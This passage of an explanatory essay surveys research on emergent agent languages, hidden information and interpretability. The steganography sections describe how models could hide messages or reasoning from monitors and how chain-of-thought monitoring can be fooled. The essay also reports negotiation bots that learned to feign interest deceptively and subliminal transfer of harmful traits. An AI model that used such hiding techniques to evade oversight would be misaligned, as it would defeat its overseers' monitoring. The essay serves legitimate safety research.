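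Most of the gain did not depend on drift. As the second row shows, six of the eight points came from letting the second program adapt while the English stayed unchanged. The programs also did better in German when the researchers rewarded readable English than when they did not. Lee and colleagues suggest that the constraints narrowed the search to a more stable set of codes.

Fluency alone is a poor check on meaning. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with an invented message that reads "democracy is a political system" but tells the receiver about two elephants and a lion. In their experiment, compared with the programs that had both rewards, those with only the fluency reward wrote English that a language model rated as slightly more natural but that had drifted further from the correct translation. An overseer would notice gibberish at once but might well trust a fluent sentence whose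 meaning had changed. None of these programs had a reward for concealing anything, so the drift was a side effect, not an attempt to hide.

### The Facebook bots

Newspapers misreported the most famous case of drift. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, June 2017) described bots that Facebook's researchers had trained to negotiate over books, hats and balls. The bots first learned to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then practised against another bot and were rewarded for getting a good deal. The researchers kept the practice partner fixed because changing both bots "led to divergence from human language". They also mixed in further training on the human negotiations.

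The researchers had noticed the drift, prevented it and reported it before the press took up the story at the end of July. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) reports that The Sun asked whether machines were taking over and that an Australian television channel spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency". According to The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017), the British stories all came from a single Facebook blog post from June.

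The researchers had changed the program, and Facebook had not shut anything down in alarm, as Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) explains. The program was a research project that was never available to Facebook's users. Dhruv Batra, one of the researchers, gave an example of how such a code might work, in which someone could say "the" five times to ask for five copies of an item. The Express Tribune's *Facebook shuts down AI robots after they started 'chatting' in their own* quotes his explanation, although its headline is false.

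The coverage raised a false alarm about the gibberish and drew attention away from a more interesting result in the paper. Some of the bots that still spoke English had learned, without being programmed to, to feign interest in an item that was worthless to them so that they could later pretend to concede it. Anyone could read their sentences, but no one could understand their purpose without knowing what each item was worth to the bot.

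### Is the receiver listening?

Before decoding a message, a researcher needs to know that it has an effect. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) separates two conditions. Positive signalling means that an agent's messages are statistically related to what it sees or does. Positive listening means that a message changes how the other agent behaves. Surprisingly, Lowe and colleagues found a case where agents developed positive signalling without positive listening.

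Two agents played a game in which each chose an action, and a table of payoffs gave the reward to each for every combination. The payoffs changed every round, and both agents could see them. Before acting, the agents exchanged messages at no cost. The researchers measured how much a message revealed about the sender's own next action by calculating the mutual information,

I = Σ p(a, m) log [p(a, m) / (p(a) p(m))],

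where the sum runs over actions a and messages m. I is zero if the message reveals nothing. In the game with two actions each, it was 0.202, and a plot of the messages seemed to show an agent announcing its plans.

Lowe and colleagues then trained new agents, replacing each message with a random symbol before it reached the receiver. No information could get through, but the messages the senders chose still predicted the senders' own actions just as well, at 0.198. They also changed the normally trained agents' messages directly, as in the signal-swapping test described earlier. This had almost no effect on what the receiver did in 89.3% of two-action games and 99.9% of eight-action games.

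This happened because the same layers of each agent's network fed both the choice of action and the choice of message. To choose actions well, those layers had to sort situations by the best action, and the messages reflected the same sorting. When the researchers never trained the part that produced messages, I was still 0.171. When they used separate networks for messages and actions, I fell to 0.028. The receivers also had little reason to listen, because they could predict the sender's action about as well from the payoffs alone.

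An observer who recorded only the messages would have correctly decoded them as announcing the next action, but would have been wrong to call them communication. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (2020) also concludes that informative messages are not evidence of communication if the receiver ignores them. Cutting the channel to see whether performance drops can mislead too. Lowe and colleagues point out that a network may fail simply because it has never received a blank message.

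### Translating a learned code

In *Translating Neuralese*, Andreas, Dragan and Klein (2017) tried to build a dictionary between English and neuralese, their name for the lists of numbers that some agents send each other instead of symbols. No one speaks both languages, so there were no parallel texts to learn from. Instead, they treated two messages as having the same meaning if they would give a listener the same beliefs about the speaker's situation.

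Let x_a be what the speaker sees and x_b what the listener sees. After a message z, the listener should believe

β(z, x_b) = p(x_a | z, x_b),

which gives a probability for each thing the speaker might be seeing. For each neuralese message z, the translator looks for the English phrase z′ that minimises

q(z, z′) = E[D(β(z, x_b) ‖ β(z′, x_b))].

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ more. E is an average over the situations in which the messages might occur.

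An alternative would be to match what listeners do instead of what they believe. Andreas and colleagues explain their choice with a language that has only the words "few" and "many" for the number of sides of a shape. A listener who speaks it must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the size of a hidden shape. If the shape is a hexagon, "many" is the more accurate translation, but in their example "few" makes the listener pull the correct lever, so a translation chosen only for its results would be false. They chose accuracy, and proved that the listener loses little reward when the match is good. If q is at most D₀ and rewards lie between 0 and 1, an ideally rational listener loses at most √(2D₀) in average reward by relying on the translation.

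The method worked well for agents that named colours. A model of a human listener did slightly better with the agents' translated messages than with human ones. The method worked much less well in a driving game, where two cars that could not see each other had to cross a junction without colliding. The listener had to guess from a message which of two situations the speaker was in. Agents reading their own language were right 85% of the time, and the model of a human reading human messages was right 77% of the time. With the agents' translated messages, the model of a human was right 57% of the time, where chance was 50%.

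That could mean that some of the cars' messages had no English equivalent. A simpler explanation is that the translator had too few phrases, since it could only choose from short messages that people had typed while playing the same game. It always returns the closest phrase it has, so a user who sees the phrase without the value of q can't tell a good match from a poor one.

### Readable protocols and what they cost

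*The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) still describes the protocols that agents learn through reinforcement as often task-specific and hard to interpret. Researchers have made these protocols easier for people to read by restricting agents to discrete symbols, but agents that trained separately often could not understand each other's symbols.

One response is to find out only what a message is about. In *Interpretable Multi-Agent Communication via Information Gating* (2025), an agent learns to choose which parts of its observation can enter the message, and a separate model links those parts to words. An overseer might learn, for example, that a message is about a door, but not what it conveys about the door. The paper stops there because forcing agents to use human-like language can impede learning or performance.

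The older experiments suggest that this loss in performance varies a lot. Kottur and colleagues' restrictions did not reduce success on familiar objects and nearly tripled it on new ones. Lee and colleagues' programs produced better German when the English stayed readable. But in that experiment, English suited the task, and the second program had already learned to read it. Two cars that need to exchange exact positions many times a second would probably do worse if they had to write sentences.

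Chen and colleagues note that language-model agents can talk in the natural language they learned before they met, whereas earlier agents had to build a code from nothing. If developers leave the models' weights alone, the kind of drift Lee and colleagues saw cannot happen, although the agents might still agree on abbreviations within a conversation. If developers train the whole group together and reward only the result, the conditions are much like those in which "child" became "punk". It is hard to say whether larger models would help. A large model has seen far more English than Lee and colleagues' programs had, which should keep its language steadier, but it could also learn a more elaborate code. Keeping some partners fixed, as Facebook's researchers did, would be an easy precaution.

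### Has any protocol resisted decoding?

Hardly anyone made a sustained attempt to decode the protocols in these experiments, which is the main reason none withstood one. Mordatch and Abbeel labelled their agents' symbols by hand. Kottur and colleagues could explain all three of their codes, including the two that weren't compositional. When Facebook's bots drifted from English, the researchers changed the training, and most later work has also tried to prevent unreadable codes instead of deciphering them. Prevention is sensible engineering, but it leaves little evidence about how hard such codes would have been to decipher.

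The best candidates for a code that is truly hard to read are those used by Andreas and colleagues' driving agents and Bouchacourt and Baroni's image agents. Andreas and colleagues used an early translator with a small stock of phrases. Bouchacourt and Baroni tested whether the symbols stood for objects, and stopped after showing that the symbols did not.

Unlike the linguists listening to Davidson's rock-tappers, anyone who took up either problem today could show the sender any scene as often as they liked and deliver any message to the receiver. With four objects, they could work out the whole dictionary in minutes. With photographs, the possible scenes are endless, so they would need a short rule for when the sender uses each symbol. If the agents rely on something like average brightness, someone could probably find the rule in an afternoon. But if they rely on a complicated combination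 of thousands of small differences between pixels, the decoder may be able to predict every symbol and still be unable to say what any of them means.

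## Can a message carry meaning that its readers do not see?

Observers of the agents in these games could see that they were exchanging symbols, even without knowing what the symbols meant. Steganography hides information in a message so that an onlooker does not know it is there, whereas encryption hides what a message says but leaves it obvious that there is a secret. Trained networks have hidden information in their output without being asked to. Because the output tends to look ordinary, the best evidence of hidden information is what the output enables a receiver to do.

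### The prisoners and the warden

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) introduced the standard example of a hidden message. Two prisoners want to plan an escape. The warden lets them exchange letters but reads every one, and will put both in solitary confinement if he finds a code. They need letters that look ordinary to him but carry the plan.

Simmons considered messages that include extra bits to prove who sent them. As he summarises in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, if a message has r bits of proof, the prisoners can use l of them for secrets, which leaves r − l bits of proof and does not affect the visible message. With 20 bits of proof, for example, a forger has about one chance in a million of guessing them. If the prisoners use five of those bits for secrets, the forger's chance rises to about one in 33,000, and the warden may never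 notice. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the hidden channel can be as hard as breaking the cipher it relies on.

Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's task as a statistical test. Let P_C(x) be the probability that an innocent prisoner writes the letter x, and P_S(x) the probability that a prisoner with a secret writes it. Cachin measures security by

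D(P_C ‖ P_S) = Σ P_C(x) log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)].

This is the same divergence that Andreas and colleagues used to compare listeners' beliefs, and it limits how well the warden can detect secrets. If he never raises a false alarm, he must miss at least a fraction 2^(−D) of the letters with secrets, which is one in eight when D is 3 and all of them when D is 0.

D can be exactly 0, at least in theory. Suppose a prisoner has always tossed a coin to decide whether to end a letter with "love" or "yours". With a key agreed on beforehand, the prisoners can turn any secret into a string that looks like coin tosses to everyone else, much as an ideally compressed message looks like noise. If the prisoner then uses that string instead of the coin to choose the endings, both remain equally likely, so the warden has no difference to detect. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* (2008) defines perfect security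 as identical probabilities with and without a hidden message, and notes that no statistical test can then reliably detect the message. The few earlier schemes that met this standard could carry almost no information per letter. But ordinary language gives a writer many free choices, and modern text generators make it more practical to hide messages in them.

### Nobody has a sample of innocent reasoning

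To use Cachin's measure, the warden has to know how innocent prisoners write. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) points out that nobody has this knowledge about a language model's chain of thought. To collect a sample of innocent reasoning, an overseer would need to know which reasoning is innocent, which is what the overseer is trying to find out. Reasoning from a different model is a poor substitute, because normal reasoning varies a lot with the model and its training.

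Researchers often ask another language model whether a text looks suspicious or illegible. This check can miss hidden content in text that looks normal, and it can flag strange text that is only a harmless by-product of training.

### A photograph inside a map

Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, found hidden information in a program that translates images. One network, F, turns an aerial photograph into a street map, and another, G, turns a map into a photograph. The researchers trained both networks on about 1,000 photographs and 1,000 maps, which did not have to match.

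Training rewarded two things. The output had to look real to further networks, called discriminators, which learned to tell generated images from genuine ones. A photograph x that passed through both networks also had to come back unchanged, so training reduced the error

|G(F(x)) − x|.

G restored details of the photographs that it should have had no way to recover from the maps. A map contains much less detail than a photograph, so photographs that differ only in the colour of a roof or the position of a tree should all produce the same map. In one photograph, a white roof had a pattern of black dots. The map showed plain grey there, yet G reproduced the dots exactly.

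When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the map, fine variation appeared in areas that had looked blank. To check whether G was using this variation, they altered the map in several ways. Adding random noise of about 3 brightness levels out of 256, which a person would not notice, changed the reconstructed photograph almost as much as stronger noise did. Saving the map as a JPEG, which loses fine detail, ruined the reconstruction. Noise that varied only over larger distances had little effect. So G was getting most of the details from a faint, fine-grained pattern rather than from the roads and buildings that people see on the map.

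The researchers also partly decoded the pattern. They edited a tree onto a field in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, G drew both trees. But when they added one of the changes to the map of another place, a tree did not always appear, so the change did not work like a word for "tree".

The training objective explains what this signal was for. F's maps had to look ordinary to the discriminators, which were in the warden's position. F and G also scored better if the map carried details that an ordinary map leaves out. Together, these two rewards set the networks a version of the prisoners' problem, though nobody intended it. Accordingly, Chu and colleagues suggest giving the map an extra channel for the missing details, to reduce the incentive to hide them.

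### Owls in the numbers

A more puzzling case comes from distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Alex Cloud and colleagues described what they call subliminal learning in 2025 and published the work in *Nature* in April 2026. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the main experiment. The researchers instructed GPT-4.1 to have a favourite animal or tree, had it write only numbers, and then trained a student on those numbers. When they asked the student about its preferences, it named the teacher's favourite more than 60% of the time. A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12% of the time.

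The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code. In another experiment, the teacher was a model with harmful tendencies. The researchers removed any numbers with bad associations, but the student still gave harmful answers. Live Science's *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep* takes its title from one such student's reply to a user who was fed up with her husband.

Cloud and colleagues saw the effect mainly when teacher and student were the same model. They also gave a mathematical reason to expect this, which Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, summarise. A simplified version goes as follows. Suppose both models start with the same weights, and that training the teacher to love owls shifts its weights by a small amount d. On any input, the teacher's output then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J records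 how much each output number changes when each weight changes slightly. One small training step that brings the student's output closer to the teacher's will shift the student's weights by

s = η Jᵀ J d,

where η is a positive number that sets the size of the step. To compare the directions of the two shifts, we multiply them weight by weight and add up the results:

s · d = η |Jd|² ≥ 0.

A square cannot be negative, so the student's weights never move against the teacher's shift, and they move partly along it whenever the two outputs differ. The calculation does not depend on what the input is about, so it applies to lists of numbers as well as to essays about birds. If the student starts from different weights, it has a different J and the conclusion no longer follows. The argument covers only small steps and a teacher that acquired its preference by training, but Cloud and colleagues also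 found the effect with teachers that were only instructed to have the preference.

In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) conclude that meaningless quirks of the weights, which teacher and student share, play a key role in passing on the preference, though they do not claim to have shown that nothing else does. They tested whether the preference travels through learned associations, such as a cat-loving model writing more nines because cats have nine lives. They added random noise to the weights of two models, Gemma and Llama, and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. If the preference depended on learned associations, the noise should have weakened the effect, but it grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

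Even so, it is possible to read the preference back out of the numbers. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, searched for the instruction s that makes a teacher's answers y to the questions x most probable, by minimising

E[−log p(y | x, s)].

In theory, the instruction the teacher actually had fits the numbers better than any other. Hu and colleagues ran the search inside the model that had written the numbers, and asked that model to put the result into words. Of 20 recovered instructions, 18 named the right animal, and one of them described an assistant "with a profound love for cats". Seven search methods that skipped asking the model never named the animal. Hu and colleagues sometimes recovered the preference from numbers that had not passed it on to any student, so those numbers evidently contained information that the usual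 way of training the student had failed to extract.

This is reminiscent of Shannon's guesser, whose dashes made sense only to an identical twin. Here the twin is another copy of the model.

Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to LoRA, a form of training that uses less computing power because it leaves a model's weights unchanged and adjusts only a small add-on. In their experiments, the effect first grew and then shrank as they made the add-on larger, and it vanished when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the instruction at the start of each conversation. In one setting, a student trained on a wolf-loving teacher's numbers mentioned wolves in 50% of its answers when the test began with the same instruction as the training. Without that instruction, the figure was 13%,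 compared with 9% for an untrained model. They found no effect in Llama 3.1, although Hadley and Gultepe's students, which used the same model, chose the teacher's animal almost every time. A failure to find subliminal learning may therefore be due more to the training settings than to the model.

Tang and colleagues then found subliminal learning when they trained all the weights, which contradicts the strongest form of Nief and colleagues' claim. They also tested how much teacher and student need to have in common. They used small language models, mostly from the Pythia family, and counted how often a student ended up with a stronger preference than every comparison student whose teacher had no preference.

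| Teacher and student | Runs that beat every comparison student | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, data in the same order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different design (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

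All of these results are too strong to be chance, so a shared starting point isn't strictly necessary. But with number data, the effect is hard to see unless the models share one, in which case it is large. The strongest results between different Pythia models often came after so much training that the student had become worse at language in general.

Tang and colleagues also found that the signal can be surprisingly crude. They replaced the teacher's lists with numbers drawn at random, keeping only how often each number appeared. This preserved between 40% and 92% of the effect in Pythia, but only between 5% and 36% in OLMo. In at least some small models, then, much of the hidden message is that certain numbers appear slightly more often. Someone could detect this by counting, but would have no way of knowing from the counts that it had anything to do with owls.

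### The steganographic gap

Human readers could see little in the maps and the numbers, but the effect on a particular receiver revealed that they carried hidden information. Anwar and colleagues turn this effect into a general measure that doesn't require a sample of text known to have no hidden message.

They start from the idea of usable information, meaning how much a message improves the decisions of a given reader. An encrypted letter contains as much information in Shannon's sense as the original, but it is useless to someone without the key. Let X be a question, Y the correct answer and Z the message. Let V be the set of decision rules d that a reader is capable of following, and let u be a score, such as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The best average score the reader can reach without the message is

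U_V(Y | X) = max E[u(Y, d(X))],

where the maximum is over the rules d in V. The usable information in the message is the improvement it makes possible:

I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X).

The measure compares two readers. The Receiver may know a code, if there is one. The Sentinel is a trusted reader of similar ability that does not know it. The steganographic gap is how much more the message helps the Receiver than the Sentinel:

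Δ = I_rec − I_sen.

Dividing by the Receiver's improvement gives the normalised gap,

Δ̃ = Δ / I_rec = 1 − I_sen / I_rec.

Suppose both readers answer yes-or-no questions and get 50% right by guessing. With the message, the Receiver gets 90% right and the Sentinel 60%. The message raises the Receiver's score by 40 points and the Sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 30 points. The normalised gap is 30/40 = 0.75, which means the Sentinel missed three quarters of the benefit that the Receiver got. This measure can mislead when a message helps very little. If the Receiver went from 50% to 52% and the Sentinel from 50% to 51%, the normalised gap would be 0.5, although the two readers differ by only one point.

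When the message is a chain of thought, the model that writes it is also the Receiver, because it then uses that reasoning. To measure the gap, the researchers give both readers the text and tell them to answer immediately, so that neither can make up for an unhelpful text by working out the answer itself.

Evaluations so far suggest that current models can hide information only to a limited extent, and unreliably. *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* (Tailor, Pan and colleagues, 2026) found that this ability varied widely among three smaller commercial models. Anwar and colleagues called it "nascent" in April 2026, and therefore tested their measure on reasoning in which they had planted the hidden content themselves.

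In the simplest test, the researchers enciphered some of the words in a model's reasoning before showing it to a Sentinel. The normalised gap rose smoothly from 0 for plain text to 1 when every word was enciphered. In a second test, they trained models to use code words while keeping track of a series of coin flips. The gap was close to zero when both readers were the same model, and 0.92 when the Receiver had the largest set of code words and the Sentinel knew none. The number of code words the Sentinel didn't know did not predict the gap. In two pairings it didn't know two of the words, but the gap was 0.29 in one and 0.70 in the other.

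The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of Sentinel. A smaller model sometimes produced a negative gap when the text was mostly plain, because it was worse at the problems and so had more to gain from reading the reasoning. On another task, a version of GPT-4.1 wrote enciphered reasoning, and a Sentinel based on GPT-4.1 gained more from it than one based on the newer GPT-5. Anwar and colleagues suggest that models from one family may have similar habits, or that GPT-5's stricter safeguards interfered. Giving a Sentinel more time to think also narrowed the gap, because it worked out more of the code words. Training another model to reword the reasoning nearly closed the gap by making the text clearer to the Sentinel without making it less useful to the Receiver.

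The choice of task matters as much. One of the ciphers changed letters but left digits alone. When readers had to solve a maths problem, the gap stayed near zero because the digits were enough, so an auditor who checked only this task would have cleared the text. But when readers had to judge from the same text whether the writer had mentioned being under evaluation, the gap rose steeply as the researchers enciphered more words.

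The most instructive case from Anwar and colleagues may be one with no gap. They trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide on each using only the summary. In the invented data, lenders always refused English applicants and always accepted Welsh ones. Training rewarded a negative tone for the English and a positive tone for the Welsh, and penalised any mention of nationality. The model reached about 90% accuracy, whereas judging by income and expenses would have given 70%. But an untrained Sentinel could predict the decision just as accurately from the summary, because the tone was easy to recognise. The normalised gap was −1, meaning the Sentinel gained twice as much from the summary as the Receiver did. Neither model could recover the applicant's nationality, even though training had tied the tone to it. So the summary revealed the decision but not the reason for it,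 and a test for hidden messages would not have flagged a discriminatory lender.

A positive gap means that the Receiver can use something in the text that the Sentinel cannot, but it does not show that anyone intended this. A gap would also appear if the Sentinel were less able, so Anwar and colleagues recommend trying several Sentinels and taking a gap more seriously if it persists with highly capable ones. Their method also needs questions with known answers, messages that the researchers can replay to different readers, effects that appear during the test, and readers that perform as well as they can. The owl numbers would probably count as steganographic by this standard, even though nobody set out to hide anything, because a copy of the teacher can get far more out of them than an unrelated model can.

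### Odd wording in a model's reasoning

Real reasoning text is harder to judge than these planted examples. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 reasons in a kind of dialect, using unusual terms in non-standard ways, that can be hard to interpret. Anwar and colleagues reproduce an example and say it is unclear whether the wording is benign or an attempt at encoded reasoning.

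There is a good case that the odd wording is benign. Lee and colleagues' translation programs came to use "punk" for "child" because their reward did not depend on good English, and something similar could happen to a chain of thought if training rewards only the final answer. An odd word might also have appeared by chance in some successful attempts and been reinforced without contributing anything. A conspicuous dialect would also be poor steganography, because the point of steganography is to avoid notice. The *Roadmap* also considers meaning hidden in subtle choices among normal words, which would not look odd.

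The words may still help o3 in a way its readers cannot follow. One test is to reword the text and see what is lost. Postal censors in the twentieth century also reworded messages. When one changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased" in a telegram, the recipient replied, "is father dead or deceased?", suggesting that the exact word carried a hidden meaning.

Anthropic uses a version of this test. It has another model reword a trained model's reasoning, trains copies of the original base model on each version, and compares how well they do. According to Anwar and colleagues, as of April 2026 Anthropic was the only leading AI company to have publicly reported a test for encoded reasoning. They doubt that its results are easy to interpret. If the copy trained on the reworded text does worse, the rewording may have dropped a legitimate step in the reasoning. If both copies do equally well,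 the hidden content may have survived the rewording, or the base model may have failed to learn the code from either version.

The steganographic gap suggests a more direct experiment: have o3 and several capable Sentinels answer questions using o3's reasoning, first with the odd words in place and then with plain substitutes. If nobody's answers changed, the words probably had no effect, although o3 might also have done the important reasoning without writing it down. If only o3's answers got worse, the words must have helped it. But that would happen whether o3 was using a private shorthand or trying to conceal its reasoning.

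## Do neural networks use concepts that people lack?

Neural networks sometimes do familiar tasks in ways that no person would choose, and some rely on patterns that people cannot see. Nobody has yet shown that a network uses a concept that people could never acquire. The closest cases involve image recognition and chess. Researchers have almost completely worked out the method of a simpler network, and their work gives an idea of what it takes to decode an unfamiliar method.

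### Addition by rotation

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small network to do modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. On an ordinary clock, 9 o'clock plus 5 hours is 2 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. The network's clock had 113 hours, so 50 + 80 = 17, because 130 − 113 = 17. The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no hint that 51 comes after 50, and trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums.

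A person would add the two numbers and subtract 113 if the total was 113 or more. The network instead represented each number as the position of a hand on each of several dials. On a dial with frequency k, each step of 1 moves the hand k/113 of a full turn, so the number a puts it at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113. On the dial with k = 14, the number 50 moves the hand 700/113 turns, leaving it 22/113 of a turn past the top. The number 80 leaves it 103/113 of a turn past the top. Adding these gives 125/113, which is the same position as 12/113. The number 17, which is 50 + 80 − 113, also puts the hand there.

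The network did not store the angles themselves. It stored the sine and cosine of each angle, and found the position of the sum with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb),

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

For 50 and 80 on this dial, the first identity gives 0.341 × 0.849 − 0.940 × (−0.528) = 0.786, which is the cosine of 12/113 of a turn. The network then scored every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which is 1 if c puts the hand in the same place as the sum. The right answer, 17, scores 1. But 25 puts the hand only 1/113 of a turn away and scores 0.998, so one dial barely separates them. The network therefore used five dials and added up the scores. If each dial counts equally, three of the possible answers come out like this:

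| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 18 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

Nanda and colleagues found this method because the activations rose and fell in regular waves as the input numbers increased. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a pattern into waves of different frequencies. Of 56 possible frequencies, only six were prominent where the numbers entered the network, and only five of those mattered later on.

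They then tested the explanation by removing parts of the network's output. Removing any one of the five frequencies made the errors much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss, the measure of error used in training, by 70%, so the other waves had been contributing only a little noise.

The network memorised its training sums within about 1,400 passes through the data. Its results on new sums stayed poor for the next 8,000 passes, then improved suddenly. But when the researchers deleted the five frequencies from half-trained versions, the deletion hurt performance on the training sums more and more over those 8,000 passes, so the network was already coming to depend on the dials. Someone who watched only the test results would have missed the ability while it was forming. The change happened partly because training also penalised large weights, and the dials needed smaller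 weights than the memorised answers did. Without that penalty or something like it, the networks never learned to do new sums.

This method is strange, but it uses no concept that people lack. Language models seem to use a related method. Pierucci and colleagues cite work that found circular representations of weekdays and months in such models. These representations help the models answer questions like "What day comes four days after Friday?"

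Multiplication on the same kind of clock looked much less readable at first. Networks learned it, but a Fourier transform showed them using all the frequencies at once, which suggested a fundamentally different algorithm. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces this apparent mess to the researchers' choice of tool. On a clock with 7 hours, for example, every number except zero is a power of 3:

| Number | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |
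|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power of 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

In arithmetic modulo 7, where only the remainder after dividing by 7 counts, one can multiply numbers by writing them as powers of 3 and adding the exponents. For example, 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 12 − 7 = 5. The network turned multiplication into addition in this way, much as a slide rule does. Under a version of the Fourier transform designed for multiplication, the network's pattern was simple again, and its neurons fell into clear groups. Before anyone tried that transform, a person could easily have thought the network's method was beyond human understanding.

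### Patterns that people cannot see

A change to a photograph of a dog can be too small for people to notice and still make an image-recognition network classify it as a cat. Researchers call such altered pictures adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argued that these small changes often alter something that does help to tell dogs from cats, whereas researchers had mostly treated the pictures as a malfunction.

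They define a feature as any number f(x) that one can compute from a picture x, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. Let y be +1 for a dog and −1 for a cat. The feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as y, so that

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some ρ above zero. It is robust if it stays useful after the most damaging change δ that an attacker may make:

E[min y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ,

where the minimum is over all permitted changes and γ is also above zero. The shape of an ear is probably robust, since nobody can turn a dog's ear into a cat's by slightly adjusting the brightness of some pixels. A faint texture might be useful without being robust. Ordinary training rewards a network for using both.

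To find out whether such fragile features are real, the researchers built a training set that would look mislabelled to any person. They took a picture of a dog, for example, changed it imperceptibly until an existing network classified it as a cat, and labelled it "cat". After changing the whole set this way, they trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. They chose the wrong labels at random in one version and by a fixed rule in the other, so that all dogs might become cats and all cats might become ships.

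| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, wrong labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 has ten kinds of picture, so guessing would be right about 10% of the time. The last row is the most convincing result. A person who learned from that training set would conclude that the animals we call dogs are cats, and would then mislabel every ordinary photograph. The new network labelled many of them correctly, so it must have learned from something in the pictures that people do not notice.

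Several replies narrow the claim without overturning it. Ilyas and colleagues report that Gabriel Goh found a little visible information leaking into the set with random labels, which accounts for a small part of the accuracy. This leak cannot explain the last row, where visible information points to the wrong answer. They also report that Preetum Nakkiran built adversarial examples from which a new network could learn nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" because they exploit blind spots in one set of weights. On current evidence, some adversarial examples reveal useful patterns in the world and others are just faults in a network.

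Researchers agree less about what the useful patterns are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) describes them as resembling noise and meaning nothing to people. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) argues that many of them are connected to features that people do recognise, and so may be easier to interpret than they look. It also allows for patterns that are accidents of how the photographs were collected. For instance, if most of the cat pictures came from one brand of camera, a trace left by that camera would predict the label "cat" on new pictures from the same source, despite having nothing to do with cats.

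*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether people fail to recognise these features because our eyes are not sharp enough or because our minds cannot take in patterns spread across a whole image. People can't see the ultraviolet markings that guide bees to nectar, but anyone can understand them from a photograph taken with a suitable camera. If the features are like that, networks have better eyesight than we do, and it would be misleading to say that they have concepts we lack. If a feature depends on thousands of pixels in a way that no short rule captures, a better camera won't help us understand it. The same difficulty arose with Bouchacourt and Baroni's image agents, and it remains unresolved.

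Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a network relies on these features, no explanation of its decisions can both make sense to people and be faithful to what the network does. That may be too strong if the features turn out to be tied to familiar ones. They also made a training set that kept only the features used by a network that was hard to fool. Ordinary training on that set produced networks that had good accuracy and were much harder to fool than networks trained on the original data. Developers can therefore steer a network away from patterns that people cannot see, though they may lose some accuracy by giving up useful information.

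### AlphaZero's lessons for grandmasters

Chess is a better place to look for unfamiliar concepts because people have studied the game for centuries and written down what they know. DeepMind's program AlphaZero became far stronger than any human player by playing against itself, without training on human games.

AlphaZero nevertheless rediscovered much of what people know about chess. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, searched its activations for concepts that chess players use and found many strong correspondences. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different network that plays at grandmaster level. They could detect human concepts, such as control of the centre, with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% accuracy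 in its deeper layers, which contribute more to its playing strength. They describe this as a drift towards "alien representations". The drop shows that human concepts become harder to detect, but it doesn't show what replaces them. The deeper layers might just be discarding information that the network has already used.

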